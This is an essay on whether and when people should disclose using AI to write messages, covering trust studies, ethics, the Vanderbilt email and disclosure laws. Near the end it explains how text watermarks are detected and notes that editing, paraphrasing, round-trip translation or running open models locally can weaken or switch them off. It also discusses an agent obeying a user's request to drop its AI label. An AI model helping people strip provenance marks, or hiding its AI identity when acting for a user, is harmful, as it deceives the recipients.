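Licenji and Hoxha (2026), in *When news is "written by artificial intelligence"*, reviewed 47 studies and found no consistent penalty for attributing news to AI. Only ten of the studies tested disclosure labels, and these mostly found no effect or one that depended on the circumstances. Readers seemed more sceptical when a label implied that AI had done everything and didn't mention human oversight.

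The Decoder's *People distrust headlines labeled as AI generated* describes two experiments with nearly 2,000 participants, in which the label "AI-generated" made headlines seem less accurate even when people had written them. Readers took the label to mean that AI had written the whole article. They may make the same assumption about a message when its sender says "I used AI", since the phrase could mean that AI corrected a comma or that it wrote a message she never read.

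More detail could correct that misunderstanding, but it may also cause problems. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) compared news articles with no disclosure, one line about AI use, or a detailed statement. About two-thirds of participants preferred the detailed version. Yet according to *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a paper on labelling social media content, detailed disclosure led readers to check sources more but trust and subscribe less. Advocates of transparency would presumably want readers to check sources, so the fall in trust isn't obviously a failure.

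Labels may also matter less when readers judge an argument rather than its author. PsyPost's *Slapping an AI generated label on political messages* describes an experiment with 1,601 US participants, in which AI labels didn't stop messages about public policies, such as importing cheaper drugs, from persuading people.

### Why the results differ

The purpose of the text explains much of the disagreement. The penalty tends to be largest when readers use the words to judge a person's feelings, and smaller when they mainly want information. But even writers of descriptive texts lost standing in the study by Nakano and colleagues. Readers in that study were judging an author, and highlighted sentences made the AI's part obvious, whereas the German readers were judging an anonymous text with an easily missed note at the bottom.

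The amount of AI help also matters, though less reliably. Heavier use led to larger penalties in the experiments by Nakano and colleagues and by Sahebi and colleagues. For light use, the results conflict. JT was penalized very little for an AI-assisted work email, and Glikson and Asscher found that an apology made with one limited tool seemed as authentic as an unaided one. But in Schilke and Reimann's experiments, admitting to using AI only for proofreading lowered trust. Nakano and colleagues recommend that senders explain what they used AI for. A non-native speaker, for example, could say it corrected their grammar. This seems sensible, but Nakano and colleagues didn't test it, and the proofreading result suggests that it won't always work.

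Nearly all of this research tests a single exchange with a stranger or an imaginary person. A real friend might value the honesty of an admission more, or be more hurt by it. A single exchange also can't show whether trust recovers over time. Sahebi and colleagues cite a study of remote professional collaboration in which AI reduced trust at first, but suitable openness about it later strengthened working relationships.

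### The choice between telling and keeping quiet

A sender who cares only about her reputation has to weigh a certain small loss against a possible larger one. Suppose that Tom's trust in Maya is a score out of 100 (all the numbers in this example are invented). If she tells him about the chatbot, the score falls by D = 6 points. If she keeps quiet and he finds out, it falls by E = 20. If he never finds out, it doesn't fall at all. Let q be the chance that he finds out. Keeping quiet then costs her qE on average, and it pays when:

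qE < D, which means q < D/E = 6/20 = 0.3

If there is a 10% chance that Tom finds out, Maya loses 2 points on average by saying nothing, which is better than telling him. She does better by telling him if the chance is 50%, because saying nothing then loses her 10 points on average.

Schilke and Reimann suggest that being upfront may ultimately be the better policy, because exposure damages trust more than an admission does. But the better policy also depends on how likely exposure is. Even if exposure does twice as much damage, its chance must exceed 50% for an admission to preserve more trust on average. The chance is probably much lower for one short text message, because neither friends nor software can reliably tell whether AI wrote it.

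If Maya uses a chatbot regularly, telling Tom can become the better choice. If each message has an independent 5% chance of being discovered, the chance that Tom finds out at least once over ten messages is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Her expected loss from silence is then 8 points. If telling him once about the habit would lose her 6 points in total, she should tell him, although she would have been better off hiding any single message.

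Both losses shrink as people come to accept AI use. Suppose Tom's objection to the AI use itself loses Maya 8 points, her honesty regains 2, and being caught hiding it would lose her another 12. These amounts give the original figures of D = 6 and E = 20. If the objection shrinks to 4 points, D falls to 2 and E to 16, and concealment is the better choice only when q is below 12.5%. Greater acceptance would therefore favour honesty, provided people still minded the concealment as much as before.

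An organisation can make concealment less attractive by punishing it. If breaking a disclosure rule carries a further penalty P, hiding AI use is worthwhile only when q(E + P) is less than D. But if nobody enforces the rule, honest people incur the disclosure penalty while others avoid it. Schilke and Reimann warn of this problem and recommend that organisations with mandatory disclosure enforce it and present AI use as a normal part of the job.

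The inequality leaves out several things that would matter to Maya. She could write the apology herself, which takes more effort but avoids both losses (unless Tom wrongly suspects her). If she uses a chatbot and says nothing, Tom could suspect it and become cooler towards her without saying so, even if he never learns the truth. An average can also be a poor guide when the worst outcome is losing a friend or a job, and a cautious person might accept a sure loss of 6 points to avoid even a small chance of that. The calculation also covers only Maya's standing with Tom, not his interest in knowing what he is forgiving, so it isn't enough to decide whether she ought to tell him.

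## When a sender owes disclosure

Maya may owe Tom the truth even if keeping quiet is better for her reputation, because he is deciding whether to forgive her based partly on what she sent him.

### The argument for a duty

The case for saying that she does runs roughly like this:

1. Tom treats Maya's apology as evidence of what she herself thought and felt.
2. Maya knows that he does.
3. If she doesn't mention the chatbot, he will believe that she found the words herself, which is false.
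4. That belief matters to him, because he would take the apology differently if he knew.
5. Knowingly leaving people with a false belief that matters to them wrongs them, at least when one's own message caused it.
6. So Maya owes Tom disclosure.

Sahebi and Montefiore make a similar argument in *People are using AI to communicate without disclosing it* (2026). They imagine a funeral at which the dead woman's best friend gives a moving eulogy that AI wrote. The friend may have wished her well, in which case the mourners are right about the friend's feelings. But they also believe that the eulogy came out of those feelings, and it didn't. Sincerity is therefore not a complete defence for the friend or for Maya.

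The evidence supports the factual premises fairly well. Recipients who are told nothing about AI mostly assume that the sender wrote the message, and senders seem to know this. In *Is it OK to have AI text your boyfriend?* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, the consumer researcher Danielle Hass describes experiments on using AI for personal messages. People who had used AI before felt just as guilty as people who hadn't, and their guilt came from a sense of being dishonest.

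The moral premise is shakier. Sahebi and Montefiore say that withholding the information is wrong if people deserve to have it, but caring about information isn't enough to deserve it. If Tom disliked OpenAI, he might care a lot about which company's chatbot Maya used, but she wouldn't wrong him by not telling him. The premise is more plausible if it applies only when the false belief is relevant to what the recipient is using the message to judge. Tom is using the apology to judge whether Maya is sorry and gave him some thought, and who composed it is relevant to both.

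### Spellcheckers, speechwriters and dyslexia

The narrower premise explains why people don't disclose using a spellchecker, since Tom isn't judging Maya's spelling. Sahebi and Montefiore point out that people would be less forgiving at a spelling bee. They treat tidied-up meeting notes much like corrected spelling, because a colleague who admires the notes has been misled, but too trivially for it to matter.

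Disclosure is harder to judge when the help falls between correcting spelling and ghostwriting. Röttger and colleagues found that even AI rewrites of people's own paragraphs changed how readers saw them, though Maya may think of a politer version of her own sentence as a kind of spelling correction. The amount of AI text is probably a poor guide. It seems better to ask whether the AI supplied something the recipient is judging, such as the thought behind an apology or the phrasing of a copywriter's cover letter.

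The example of the spellchecker also suggests that the duty to disclose could end as expectations change. People no longer assume that a correctly spelled message comes from a good speller, so a sender who doesn't mention the software deceives no one. If people also stopped assuming that senders choose their own wording, a sender who didn't mention a chatbot would no longer deceive them either.

People often don't disclose human help with their writing either. In September 2026 the investor Stanley Druckenmiller said he wasn't embarrassed to have used AI for an opinion piece in the *Wall Street Journal*, and the paper's opinion editor defended him, saying the ideas were his. Fortune (2026) asked why AI should be any different from the ghostwriters that public figures have always had.

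The comparison works for Druckenmiller, because readers of a billionaire's column probably expect that somebody helped. Tom doesn't expect Maya to have a speechwriter. Where people don't expect help, they seem to mind human helpers nearly as much as AI. Wei, Kang and Liu, in *What if I Use Help for This?*, asked 114 US adults about 25 things a close friend might do for them. Participants rated how inappropriate and bothersome it would be if the friend relied on strangers in an online community such as Reddit, or on an AI system, instead of doing it alone. On a scale from 1 to 7, where higher means more objectionable, the ratings included these:

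| What the friend does | Help from people online | Help from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends a news story | 2.62 | 2.85 |
| Writes a letter of gratitude | 3.37 | 3.90 |
| Writes about their feelings for the friendship | 4.78 | 4.84 |
| Writes a birthday card | 5.09 | 5.14 |
| Writes supportive messages in a time of need | 4.53 | 5.34 |
| Recommends a romantic partner | 5.82 | 5.55 |

Only 10 to 16 people rated each item, so the differences between rows are rough, and there is no obvious reason for a birthday card to be more personal than a letter of gratitude. The similarity between the columns is more informative. Across all 25 items, the average rating was 3.78 for human help and 4.02 for AI, and people who objected more to one tended to object more to the other (a correlation of 0.81). They objected more when the act called for sincere effort or personal judgment. If there is a duty to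 disclose, it probably isn't specific to AI, and Maya would owe Tom much the same admission if her sister had written the apology.

The most serious objection to a disclosure rule is that it would only slightly embarrass most people but could do much more harm to those who need the help. A dyslexic sender who discloses her use of AI must either reveal her dyslexia to explain it or risk recipients deciding that she is lazy. Some people the Associated Press interviewed made exceptions for dyslexia and for couples who don't share a native language.

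The argument can allow for this in two ways. First, a sender who works out what she wants to say and has AI fix the language has less to disclose, because the recipient's beliefs about what matters are mostly true. Second, where silence does mislead, other considerations can outweigh the wrong. Sahebi and Montefiore accept that the friend at the funeral might permissibly say nothing if grief had left her unable to write the eulogy in time. Neither point helps a dyslexic sender who asks AI to supply the feelings, or an applicant with weak English who wants a job writing English, since the employer is trying to find out about that weakness.

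### What senders and recipients expect of each other

Senders and recipients disagree about how often disclosure is necessary. Fang, Wen and Lee (2026), in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, gave each of 727 US participants a short description of someone using AI to write a personal statement, cover letter, software tutorial, history article, science fiction story or travel blog. Each description included a note that no rule forbade AI. Some participants imagined being the writer and others the reader, and all answered yes or no to whether disclosure was necessary.

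The researchers report that the odds of a yes were 79.7% lower among writers than among readers. That figure strictly applies to cases where the writer had no clear plan and let the AI take the lead (with the study's other factors also at their low settings). In their statistical model, the gap between writers and readers, measured in log-odds, is −1.593 in such cases. When the writer steers the AI towards a definite plan, it becomes:

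−1.593 + 1.547 = −0.046

This means the writers' odds are only about 5% lower. Readers and writers nearly agree about disclosure when the writer steers the AI, but disagree sharply when the AI leads. Letting the AI lead more than tripled the odds that readers wanted disclosure. It slightly lowered the odds among writers, but that drop could be due to chance.

Readers were also more likely to want disclosure when the writer had pasted in the AI's text with few changes, or couldn't have produced something similar alone. The writer's effort had no detectable effect. This is surprising, given how much effort seems to matter in apologies, but none of the six texts was a personal message. Participants who saw no need for disclosure gave reasons such as the AI being like "having a friend to bounce ideas off".

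People also expect different behaviour from others than from themselves. In *Fears about AI-mediated communication are grounded in different expectations*, Purcell, Dong and colleagues (2023) showed representative samples of people in the UK and US some examples of AI tools that alter text, voice or video. The *British Journal of Psychology* has since published the research, according to Setionago's September 2026 article, *Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication*. The data date from 2021 and 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

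In the first study, 477 UK adults rated the acceptability of open use at 3.41 out of 5 and secret use at 2.72. Every participant rated both, so the contrast was obvious. In the second, 765 US adults each rated only one kind of use, and the difference was smaller and not statistically significant (56.9 out of 100 for open use and 53.6 for secret use). People seem to prefer openness when someone draws their attention to it, and otherwise may not think about it much.

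The difference between self and others was much larger. The US participants put the likelihood that others would use the tools at 71.4 out of 100 and their own likelihood at 40.4. Setionago's headline describes this gap as a double standard. In the usual kind, people excuse in themselves what they condemn in others, but these participants rated their own use as slightly less acceptable than other people's (52.9 against 57.6).

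Purcell and colleagues conclude that people expect others to use the tools irresponsibly. Their evidence is that a participant who found a tool 10 points more acceptable was about 8 points likelier to expect to use it, but only about 3 points likelier to expect others to. A more innocent explanation is that other people act on their own standards, so a participant's view of what is acceptable shouldn't predict others' behaviour very well. Whatever its source, the belief could do harm, since senders who think everyone else uses AI secretly have less reason to disclose their own use.

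### The Vanderbilt email

In February 2023, a gunman killed three students and injured five others at Michigan State University. On 16 February, the Office of Equity, Diversity and Inclusion at Vanderbilt University's Peabody College emailed the college's community a condolence letter written using ChatGPT. According to CBS News' *Vanderbilt apologizes for ChatGPT-generated letter on Michigan State shooting*, the letter opened by calling the "recent Michigan shootings" a tragic reminder of the importance of taking care of each other. It then discussed respect, understanding and inclusive environments. Two deans and a graduate assistant signed it.

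The Peabody EDI Office disclosed that it had used AI to write its email about the Michigan State shooting. The Los Angeles Times' *After Michigan shooting, one university used ChatGPT to offer help to students* (2023) reported that a line in small print near the signatures read "Paraphrase from OpenAI's ChatGPT AI language model, personal communication", followed by the date. In The Vanderbilt Hustler's *Peabody EDI Office responds to MSU shooting with email written using ChatGPT* (2023), Laith Kayat, a student whose sister attended Michigan State, called the use of ChatGPT "disgusting". Bethanie Stauffer, a recent graduate, saw a "sick and twisted irony" in having a computer write about community. The student newspaper also noted that the email referred to several shootings when there had been one, and that apart from a single mention of Peabody it could have come from any university.

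The next evening Nicole Joseph, one of the two deans, apologised for "poor judgment" and wrote that using ChatGPT in a time of sorrow contradicted the college's values. A university spokesperson said that Vanderbilt did not use AI to generate messages. On 18 February both deans stepped back from their roles, and the head of the college, Camilla Benbow, apologised for a message that had "missed the crucial need for personal connection and empathy". The Vanderbilt Hustler reported that the message had skipped the usual review and that the deans returned to their posts on 11 April.

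The office disclosed that it had used AI, so a failure to disclose can't explain most of the anger. Students objected that the senders had not taken the time to think about the shooting and find their own words. Joseph also apologized for using ChatGPT, not for how she had disclosed it. In a sense the note worked as a disclosure should, because readers learned how the email was written and took it less seriously as a result. Even a sender who is completely open about using AI may have delegated something that people wanted her to do herself.

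The note was also a poor disclosure. It appeared in small print after the text, and the word "paraphrase" did not make clear how much the signatories had contributed. One student asked, "Who knows precisely what was paraphrased", and added that such a citation would lose marks in class.

Other administrators could have drawn the unfortunate lesson that they should leave out such a note. Without it, the email might have passed as another bland official statement. The newspaper did run the email through OpenAI's own detection tool, which rated it as likely AI-generated, but the tool caught only 26% of AI text, and the reporters presumably thought to use it because of the note.

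### Three rules compared

A sender who accepts some duty of openness could always disclose her use of AI, disclose it whenever the recipient would care, or not mention it but never deny it if asked. The table applies these rules to four messages in which AI did more than correct the spelling.

| Message | Always disclose | Disclose when the recipient would care | Never deny when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
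| Condolence letter | Mention any help, even with one awkward sentence | Mention AI if it supplied the thoughts | Say nothing, as mourners are unlikely to ask |
| Work email | Add a note to every message | Usually say nothing, except in praise, apologies and the like | Say nothing unless a colleague asks |
| Dating chat | Mention it from the opening line | Mention it once the match is judging the sender by the messages | Say nothing until the match gets suspicious |
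| Reference letter | Mention any help | Mention AI if it supplied any of the assessment | Say nothing, as readers seldom get a chance to ask |

Always disclosing spares the sender from judging her own case, but it works badly for work email. If every message carried a note about AI, colleagues would stop reading the notes, including the few that mattered. Most people don't seem to want them either. In the survey of US professionals that PsyPost described, 93% still regarded a supervisor as the author of a lightly assisted email, and the researcher Peter Cardon said people generally consider small AI edits to work emails appropriate. Only 25% saw the supervisor as the author when the help was heavy, so the case against disclosure is weaker for a congratulatory note that AI mostly wrote.

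A sender should at least refuse to lie when asked, but this protects only people who ask, and recipients who don't suspect AI have no reason to. Honesty when asked is more useful in dating, where some people do become suspicious. In their study of Reddit posts about AI in romantic messages, Wang and Luppi quote a user who insists that "The feelings are mine" and that AI only helps with the wording. But negative responses to disclosure far outnumbered positive ones. One commenter complained that a man had "let you believe the words were his own", which is close to the premise about false belief. People may be more likely to post when they feel wronged, so the posts can't show how most partners react.

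The argument for a duty best supports disclosing AI use when the recipient would care, provided that "care" means caring about something the message is supposed to show. The weakness of this rule is that the sender decides whether the recipient would care. Fang and colleagues' results suggest that when the AI took the lead, readers most want to know and writers most underestimate that wish. Sarah Newman of Harvard's metaLAB suggested to the Associated Press that people considering AI for their wedding vows imagine telling their partner, and not use it if that would make them uncomfortable. This check catches some self-deception, but it would let a shameless sender through and stop a dyslexic one who had done nothing wrong.

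For a condolence letter, Newman's advice not to use AI may be better than any of the three rules. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* reports six studies with nearly 4,000 UK participants, who judged AI users most harshly for personal tasks such as love letters, apologies and wedding vows. The bereaved have enough to deal with already, and two plain sentences that the sender wrote would probably do them more good than a polished page with a note disclosing AI use. The philosopher Kelly Weirich calls the practice "emotional outsourcing" in a Prindle Institute essay, but she allows that seeking help can be an act of care when someone feels unable to express what the other person deserves. A sender in that position could say so in the letter, and the admission might come across as sympathy.

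The reader of a reference letter mostly wants the referee's honest assessment of the candidate. If a referee gives AI detailed notes and checks every claim in the result, the reader is right to believe the letter contains that assessment, and the referee has little to disclose. If he asks for "a glowing reference for a hard-working student" and signs whatever comes back, the reader is misled. Disclosing this may hurt the candidate, who had no say in how he wrote the letter. That risk is a reason for him to assess her himself, but a poor excuse for not disclosing that he didn't.

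### Norms at work and in schools

In workplaces, people seem to worry at least as much about who checked a document as about who wrote it. For *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 Microsoft employees and surveyed 1,534 about what they value in colleagues and in AI. They call what co-workers expect of one another when preparing, sharing and taking responsibility for work done with AI "AI work etiquette". Respondents also explained their ratings of AI on qualities such as owning the result, and in 59% of those explanations they said accountability had to stay with people.

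Choudhuri and colleagues argue that disclosure doesn't by itself make it fair to hand AI-generated work to a colleague. They cite a survey in which 38% of US desk workers had received "workslop", AI-generated work that took them an estimated 3.4 hours a month to deal with. Someone who forwards a report with the words "AI wrote this" has been honest, but if she hasn't checked it, her colleague has to. Choudhuri and colleagues also cite research in which workers assumed that clients could spot AI use and so disclosed it only passively, even though clients wanted to be told. In practice, those workers roughly followed the rule of never denying AI use.

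The teachers in Punjab whom Farooq and colleagues interviewed had no official guidance on using AI and disagreed about what to tell students. One said he would always tell them. Another expected students to dismiss AI-assisted feedback as worthless, but was happy to disclose AI marking that followed a rubric, because he could explain the method. A third accepted disclosure for formal assessment but resisted it for welcome notes and personal remarks, which he meant to convey care. The argument for a duty to disclose applies more strongly to these personal messages, because students read a kind remark as evidence of what the teacher feels. Exempting them makes sense only as a way to protect their effect.

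Several government-school teachers avoided the problem by not using AI to mark quizzes, even though the quizzes had answer keys. They expected students to look for signs of the teacher's own effort.

The one student in the study cared mainly about whether the teacher had read the work. The student accepted AI wording if it carried the teacher's own judgment, but not feedback the teacher had pasted in unread, and would see undisclosed AI use as a reason to seek help from someone else. One student's view can't be generalized, but it suggests that a useful disclosure would say whether the teacher read and judged the work. "I used AI" leaves that unclear, so a teacher could instead write, "I read your essay, marked it against the rubric and used AI to word the comments." Farooq and colleagues recommend testing whether statements like this preserve trust.

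## What disclosure laws require

Whatever Maya owes Tom morally, she almost certainly doesn't owe him disclosure by law. The main statutes on AI disclosure bind the companies that make AI tools and, in some places, people who publish AI text. They mostly leave alone a person who writes to a friend. (Laws against sending messages in someone else's name are a separate matter.)

### The EU's three duties

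The most detailed rules are in Article 50 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. It distinguishes providers, which develop AI systems and offer them under their own name, from deployers, which use AI systems under their own authority. OpenAI is the provider of ChatGPT, and a newspaper whose editors use ChatGPT is a deployer. Three of the article's duties concern text:

| Duty | Who has it | Main exceptions |
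|---|---|---|
| Mark AI output so that software can detect it | Provider | Standard editing, or changes that don't substantially alter what the user supplied |
| Make sure people know they are dealing with an AI | Provider | Cases where this is obvious |
| Label published AI text on matters of public interest | Deployer | Text that a person has reviewed and for which someone holds editorial responsibility |

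All three duties now apply in full. They took effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, gave providers of generative systems already on the market four more months to start marking their output. That grace period ended on 2 December, as Jarovsky (2026) notes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. The maximum fine for breaching any of these duties is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized firms.

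The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) is the main guide to the details. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could read the article differently. The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), by Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, turns the duties to mark and label content into practical steps. Signing it gives a company a simpler way to show that it complies, though not conclusive proof. According to the European Commission (2026), about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the part on marking.

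### How the marking duty treats Maya's apologies

The company that corrects Maya's spelling doesn't have to mark the result, because the European Commission counts spellchecking as standard editing. The Commission also exempts translation, which would cover the apology she wrote in Portuguese, and assistive devices that only turn a disabled person's own input into speech or text. The company must mark text that its AI generates from notes or a one-line request.

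The politer version of her sentence is harder to classify. The Commission exempts "minor stylistic polishing" that leaves the substance, meaning, style and message unchanged. It does not exempt rewriting that changes style, structure and meaning. Making an apology less abrupt arguably changes its style, and perhaps its meaning too.

In any case, the mark is meant for software to read, and this duty doesn't require anyone to put a visible label on the message Tom receives.

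### Agents that write as their users

The duty to reveal an AI is more useful to him. If Maya's agent answers his hurt message by itself, its provider must have designed it to disclose that it is an AI acting for Maya. One of the Commission's examples is an agent's email with an AI label at the top. The exception for obvious cases would rarely apply to a reply in Maya's name, because the Commission limits it to cases where an average person would have almost no doubt that they are dealing with an AI.

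This duty doesn't apply if Maya reads the agent's draft and sends it herself, since Tom is then dealing with her. But a provider isn't exempt just because it gives her the chance to intervene. The Commission's exemption is for output that people have "properly reviewed and sent".

It is less clear what happens if Maya tells her agent to leave out the label. As a private user she has no disclosure duty, so responsibility would presumably stay with the provider, whose agent shouldn't have obeyed her.

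### Published text and the exception for human review

A deployer has to label AI text only if it is published, aims to inform the public and concerns a matter of public interest. The European Commission defines public interest broadly enough to include politics, health, consumer safety and any economic or cultural development that people might debate. Text counts as published if a fairly large and indeterminate number of unrelated people can read it. This excludes private correspondence, including work correspondence, and posts in a small, closed chat group.

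Even published text needs no label if it meets two conditions:

1. Someone with relevant knowledge has examined its substance, or an editor with the power to change or reject it has done so. This must include checking the facts. A grammar check isn't enough, and neither is a second AI.
2. A person or organisation holds legal responsibility for publishing it, and readers can easily find out who that is and how to get in touch.

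The exception no longer applies if an AI makes substantive changes after the review. A publisher that can't use the exception must put a visible label on the text. Under the code, the label must contain the letters "AI" and can go near the headline.

The exception makes sense if the aim is to protect readers from unchecked claims, but it does little for readers who want to know whose words they are reading. A newspaper could publish a senator's column written entirely by AI without labeling it, as long as an editor checked the column and the newspaper took responsibility for it. Most of the AI-assisted opinion pieces that Russell and colleagues detected in leading American newspapers would probably qualify. The exception is close to the endorsement view of authorship, except that the person who takes responsibility for the text can be an editor rather than the named writer.

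Self-published writers can apparently use the exception too. The Commission denies it to a self-published book on climate change that no competent person has reviewed, which suggests that a knowledgeable author who checked an AI draft and accepted responsibility for it could publish it without a label.

### Personal use

People who use AI for purely personal, non-professional activities have no duties as deployers. The Commission's examples include students who have AI write their homework and people who post deepfakes on social media in a personal capacity. A retired teacher could therefore post an AI-written attack on the town council to thousands of followers without labelling it. The exemption ends when someone regularly earns money from the activity or acts for an employer.

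### Why marks on text get lost

Image files, Word documents and PDFs can carry hidden notes about their origin, called metadata. Metadata is attached to the file, so it is lost if Maya copies an apology from a document and pastes it into a text message. Bontcheva and colleagues therefore ask for two layers of marking on most content but only one on plain text, a watermark in the words.

A watermark works by slightly changing which words the AI chooses. In a design that Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues described in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), the software sorts its vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens (words or pieces of words) before choosing each new one. The sorting looks random but depends on the token before. The software then makes green tokens a little more likely. Readers don't notice, but a detector that knows the sorting rule can count the green tokens.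 If each list contains half of the vocabulary, about half the tokens in ordinary text should be green. For a text of T tokens, of which G are green, the detector calculates:

z = (G − T/2) / (√T / 2)

The result is how many standard deviations the green count is above the count expected by chance. Suppose the watermark raises the share of green tokens to 60% (an invented figure), and heavy editing later removes the effect from half the tokens.

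| Text | Green tokens | z | Chance that unmarked text would have as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apology of 40 tokens | 24 | 1.3 | 13% |
| Message of 200 tokens | 120 | 2.8 | 0.3% |
| The same message after heavy editing | 110 | 1.4 | 9% |
| Article of 1,000 tokens | 600 | 6.3 | Less than one in a billion |

Commercial watermarks may work differently, but a short text contains less evidence for any method to use, so the code requires a watermark only in texts of at least 200 tokens, about 150 English words. Maya's apology, like most text messages, would be too short to require one.

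This kind of watermark survives copying and pasting because the words stay the same. Editing weakens it, as does having another AI paraphrase the text or translate it into another language and back. The code's signatories must test their watermarks against such changes. OpenAI's tests show that editing can weaken its watermark, as Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*. People who run an open model on their own computers may also be able to switch the watermark off. Article 50 allows for some of these limits by requiring marks to be robust and reliable only "as far as this is technically feasible" (*Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*).

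OpenAI announced its watermark, textGrain, in October 2026. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* that it applies to eligible EU users of ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex, and that business customers who build on OpenAI's models can opt in anywhere. Anthropic had explained in August how it would mark Claude's text. Experts rejected some people's fears that watermarks would make AI writing worse, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026).

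Tom probably couldn't check for a watermark even in a long message. The code lets companies restrict text detection for now to verified experts such as journalists, researchers and regulators, because detection is less reliable for text. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) describes text watermarking as an early technology with "significant limitations", and the company is giving researchers access first. Ball's *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (2026) calls this "Machine-Only Transparency", because a provider can obey the law while the friend who receives the content learns nothing. The criticism is fair, but giving everyone an unreliable detector could do more harm, since people would use it to accuse friends who had written their own messages.

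Tom could run a long message through a detector that needs no watermark. Bontcheva and colleagues considered such detectors too immature to meet the legal standard. Pangram did well in Desai and colleagues' test, so that judgment now looks too pessimistic for long texts.

### China and South Korea

China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, require companies that generate text with AI to add a visible notice, for example at the beginning or end of the text, and a hidden label in the metadata of files. Users can ask for text without the visible notice, but the company must first explain the users' own labelling duties and then keep a record for at least six months.

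Unlike the EU, China also puts duties on ordinary people. Anyone who posts AI-generated content online has to declare it, and nobody may maliciously remove or hide a label. Platforms must look for hidden labels and other traces of AI, and then tell readers that a post is AI-generated, possibly AI-generated or suspected of being so. China's labeling measures contain no exception for text that a person has reviewed. They set no fines of their own, and regulators punish violations under other laws.

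A system like this gives readers more information, at least if people obey it. But a platform can also misjudge a post that its author wrote unaided and formally label it "suspected."

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires businesses that offer generative AI to tell users in advance that a service uses AI and to label what it generates. A label that only machines can read is acceptable if the business also tells the user. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), but the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. People who merely use an AI tool have no duty to label what they write with it, so the business would have to tell Maya that she was using AI, but no one would have to tell Tom.

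### California and federal rules in the United States

California's AI Transparency Act requires large AI companies to offer a free detection tool and to mark images, video and audio, but it doesn't cover text. The penalty is $5,000 per violation. The legislature postponed the Act's start from January to 2 August 2026, when Article 50 also takes effect.

California's older bot disclosure law, in force since July 2019, covers text. It forbids using a bot to mislead people in the state about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a commercial transaction or influence their vote. Anyone who clearly discloses that the account is a bot is not liable under the law. The law has no penalty of its own, but public prosecutors can seek up to $2,500 per violation under the state's unfair competition law.

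The definition of a bot covers only an account whose actions or posts are all, or nearly all, not the work of a person. An agent that answers some of Maya's messages from her usual account might therefore not count as a bot, even if the agent were selling her sofa.

The closest federal rule covers reviews, which readers take as one customer's own experience. Since October 2024, a Federal Trade Commission rule has barred businesses from creating, buying or selling reviews by people who don't exist or who never used the product. Knowing violations can cost more than $50,000 each. The rule prohibits false claims about the reviewer or the experience, whether a person or an AI wrote the review. A real customer can still have a chatbot write up her real experience without disclosing it.

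The agency has been less consistent about the tools. In 2024 it issued an order against Rytr, a writing assistant that could turn a few words into a detailed review full of invented details. It set the order aside in December 2025.

### Five cases

The table shows how these rules apply to five uses of AI, assuming that a person sends or posts the text in the first four and that the agent in the fifth acts alone.

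| Case | EU | China | South Korea | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private apology | Nobody has to tell the recipient | No clear duty to tell the recipient | Nobody has to tell the recipient | Nobody has to tell the recipient |
| Dating profile | Nobody has to tell matches | The user declares it when posting, and the platform labels it for matches | Nobody has to tell matches | Nobody has to tell matches |
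| Signed opinion article | A professional writer or publisher tells readers, unless the review exception applies | Whoever posts it online declares it, and the platform labels it for readers | A writer or publisher who only uses the tool has no duty | Nobody has to tell readers |
| Campaign text in a candidate's name | The campaign tells readers, unless the review exception applies | As for the opinion article | A campaign that only uses the tool has no duty | The campaign has no duty if a person sends it |
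| Agent replying as its user | The provider makes the agent tell the recipient | The provider labels its output, but it is unclear whether the recipient must see the label | The company tells its user, but apparently not the recipient | Whoever uses a bot tells the recipient if it would otherwise deceive them to make a sale or win a vote |
| Penalty for breaking the duty | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | Depends on other laws | Up to 30 million won, after the grace period | Up to $2,500 per violation |

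EU and Chinese rules differ most clearly on the dating profile. In the EU, it may count as published because many strangers can read it, but it isn't about a matter of public interest and its author is acting personally. In China, the author has to declare AI text simply because it is online. People on dating apps told Ante they mainly minded AI use in the chat that follows, but in both places someone can have a chatbot script every private message to a match without any clear legal duty to admit it.

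The rules for campaign text depend largely on how it reaches voters. In the EU, an AI-written statement on a candidate's website needs a label unless someone has properly checked it, and the same is probably true of a mass email. A message to one named voter looks more like private correspondence. If an AI answers voters' replies, as with the campaign bot that Hancock and colleagues imagined, the provider's duty to reveal the AI applies instead. The bot could also break California's law if the campaign used it to deceive voters. Separate EU rules require paid political advertising to name its sponsor, but that doesn't tell voters who or what wrote the text.

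### Whether the law should leave private messages alone

The first reason to leave them alone is that enforcement would be intrusive. A regulator could find out whether Maya's apology came from a chatbot only by reading her messages or obtaining her chat history, and either would be far more intrusive than the wrong it was meant to prevent. The EU's code lets companies log their AI's output to help with detection, but Bontcheva and colleagues state that this creates no general commitment to log prompts or users' interactions.

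An unenforced rule would be little better, since it would burden only honest senders. It would also have to define how much AI help requires disclosure, which the Commission has already found hard to do even for companies that have lawyers. The definition would affect dyslexic people and second-language writers most often.

One objection is that the law protects people where they need it least. Readers of an AI-written weather warning mostly want accurate information, whereas Tom is trying to judge a friend and is unlikely to think of asking about AI. The law's defenders would reply that Article 50 has other aims. The European Commission lists fraud, impersonation and manipulation at scale among the risks it is meant to reduce, and a single insincere apology is none of these. This reasonably explains the law's present shape, but it doesn't show that the private harm is small.

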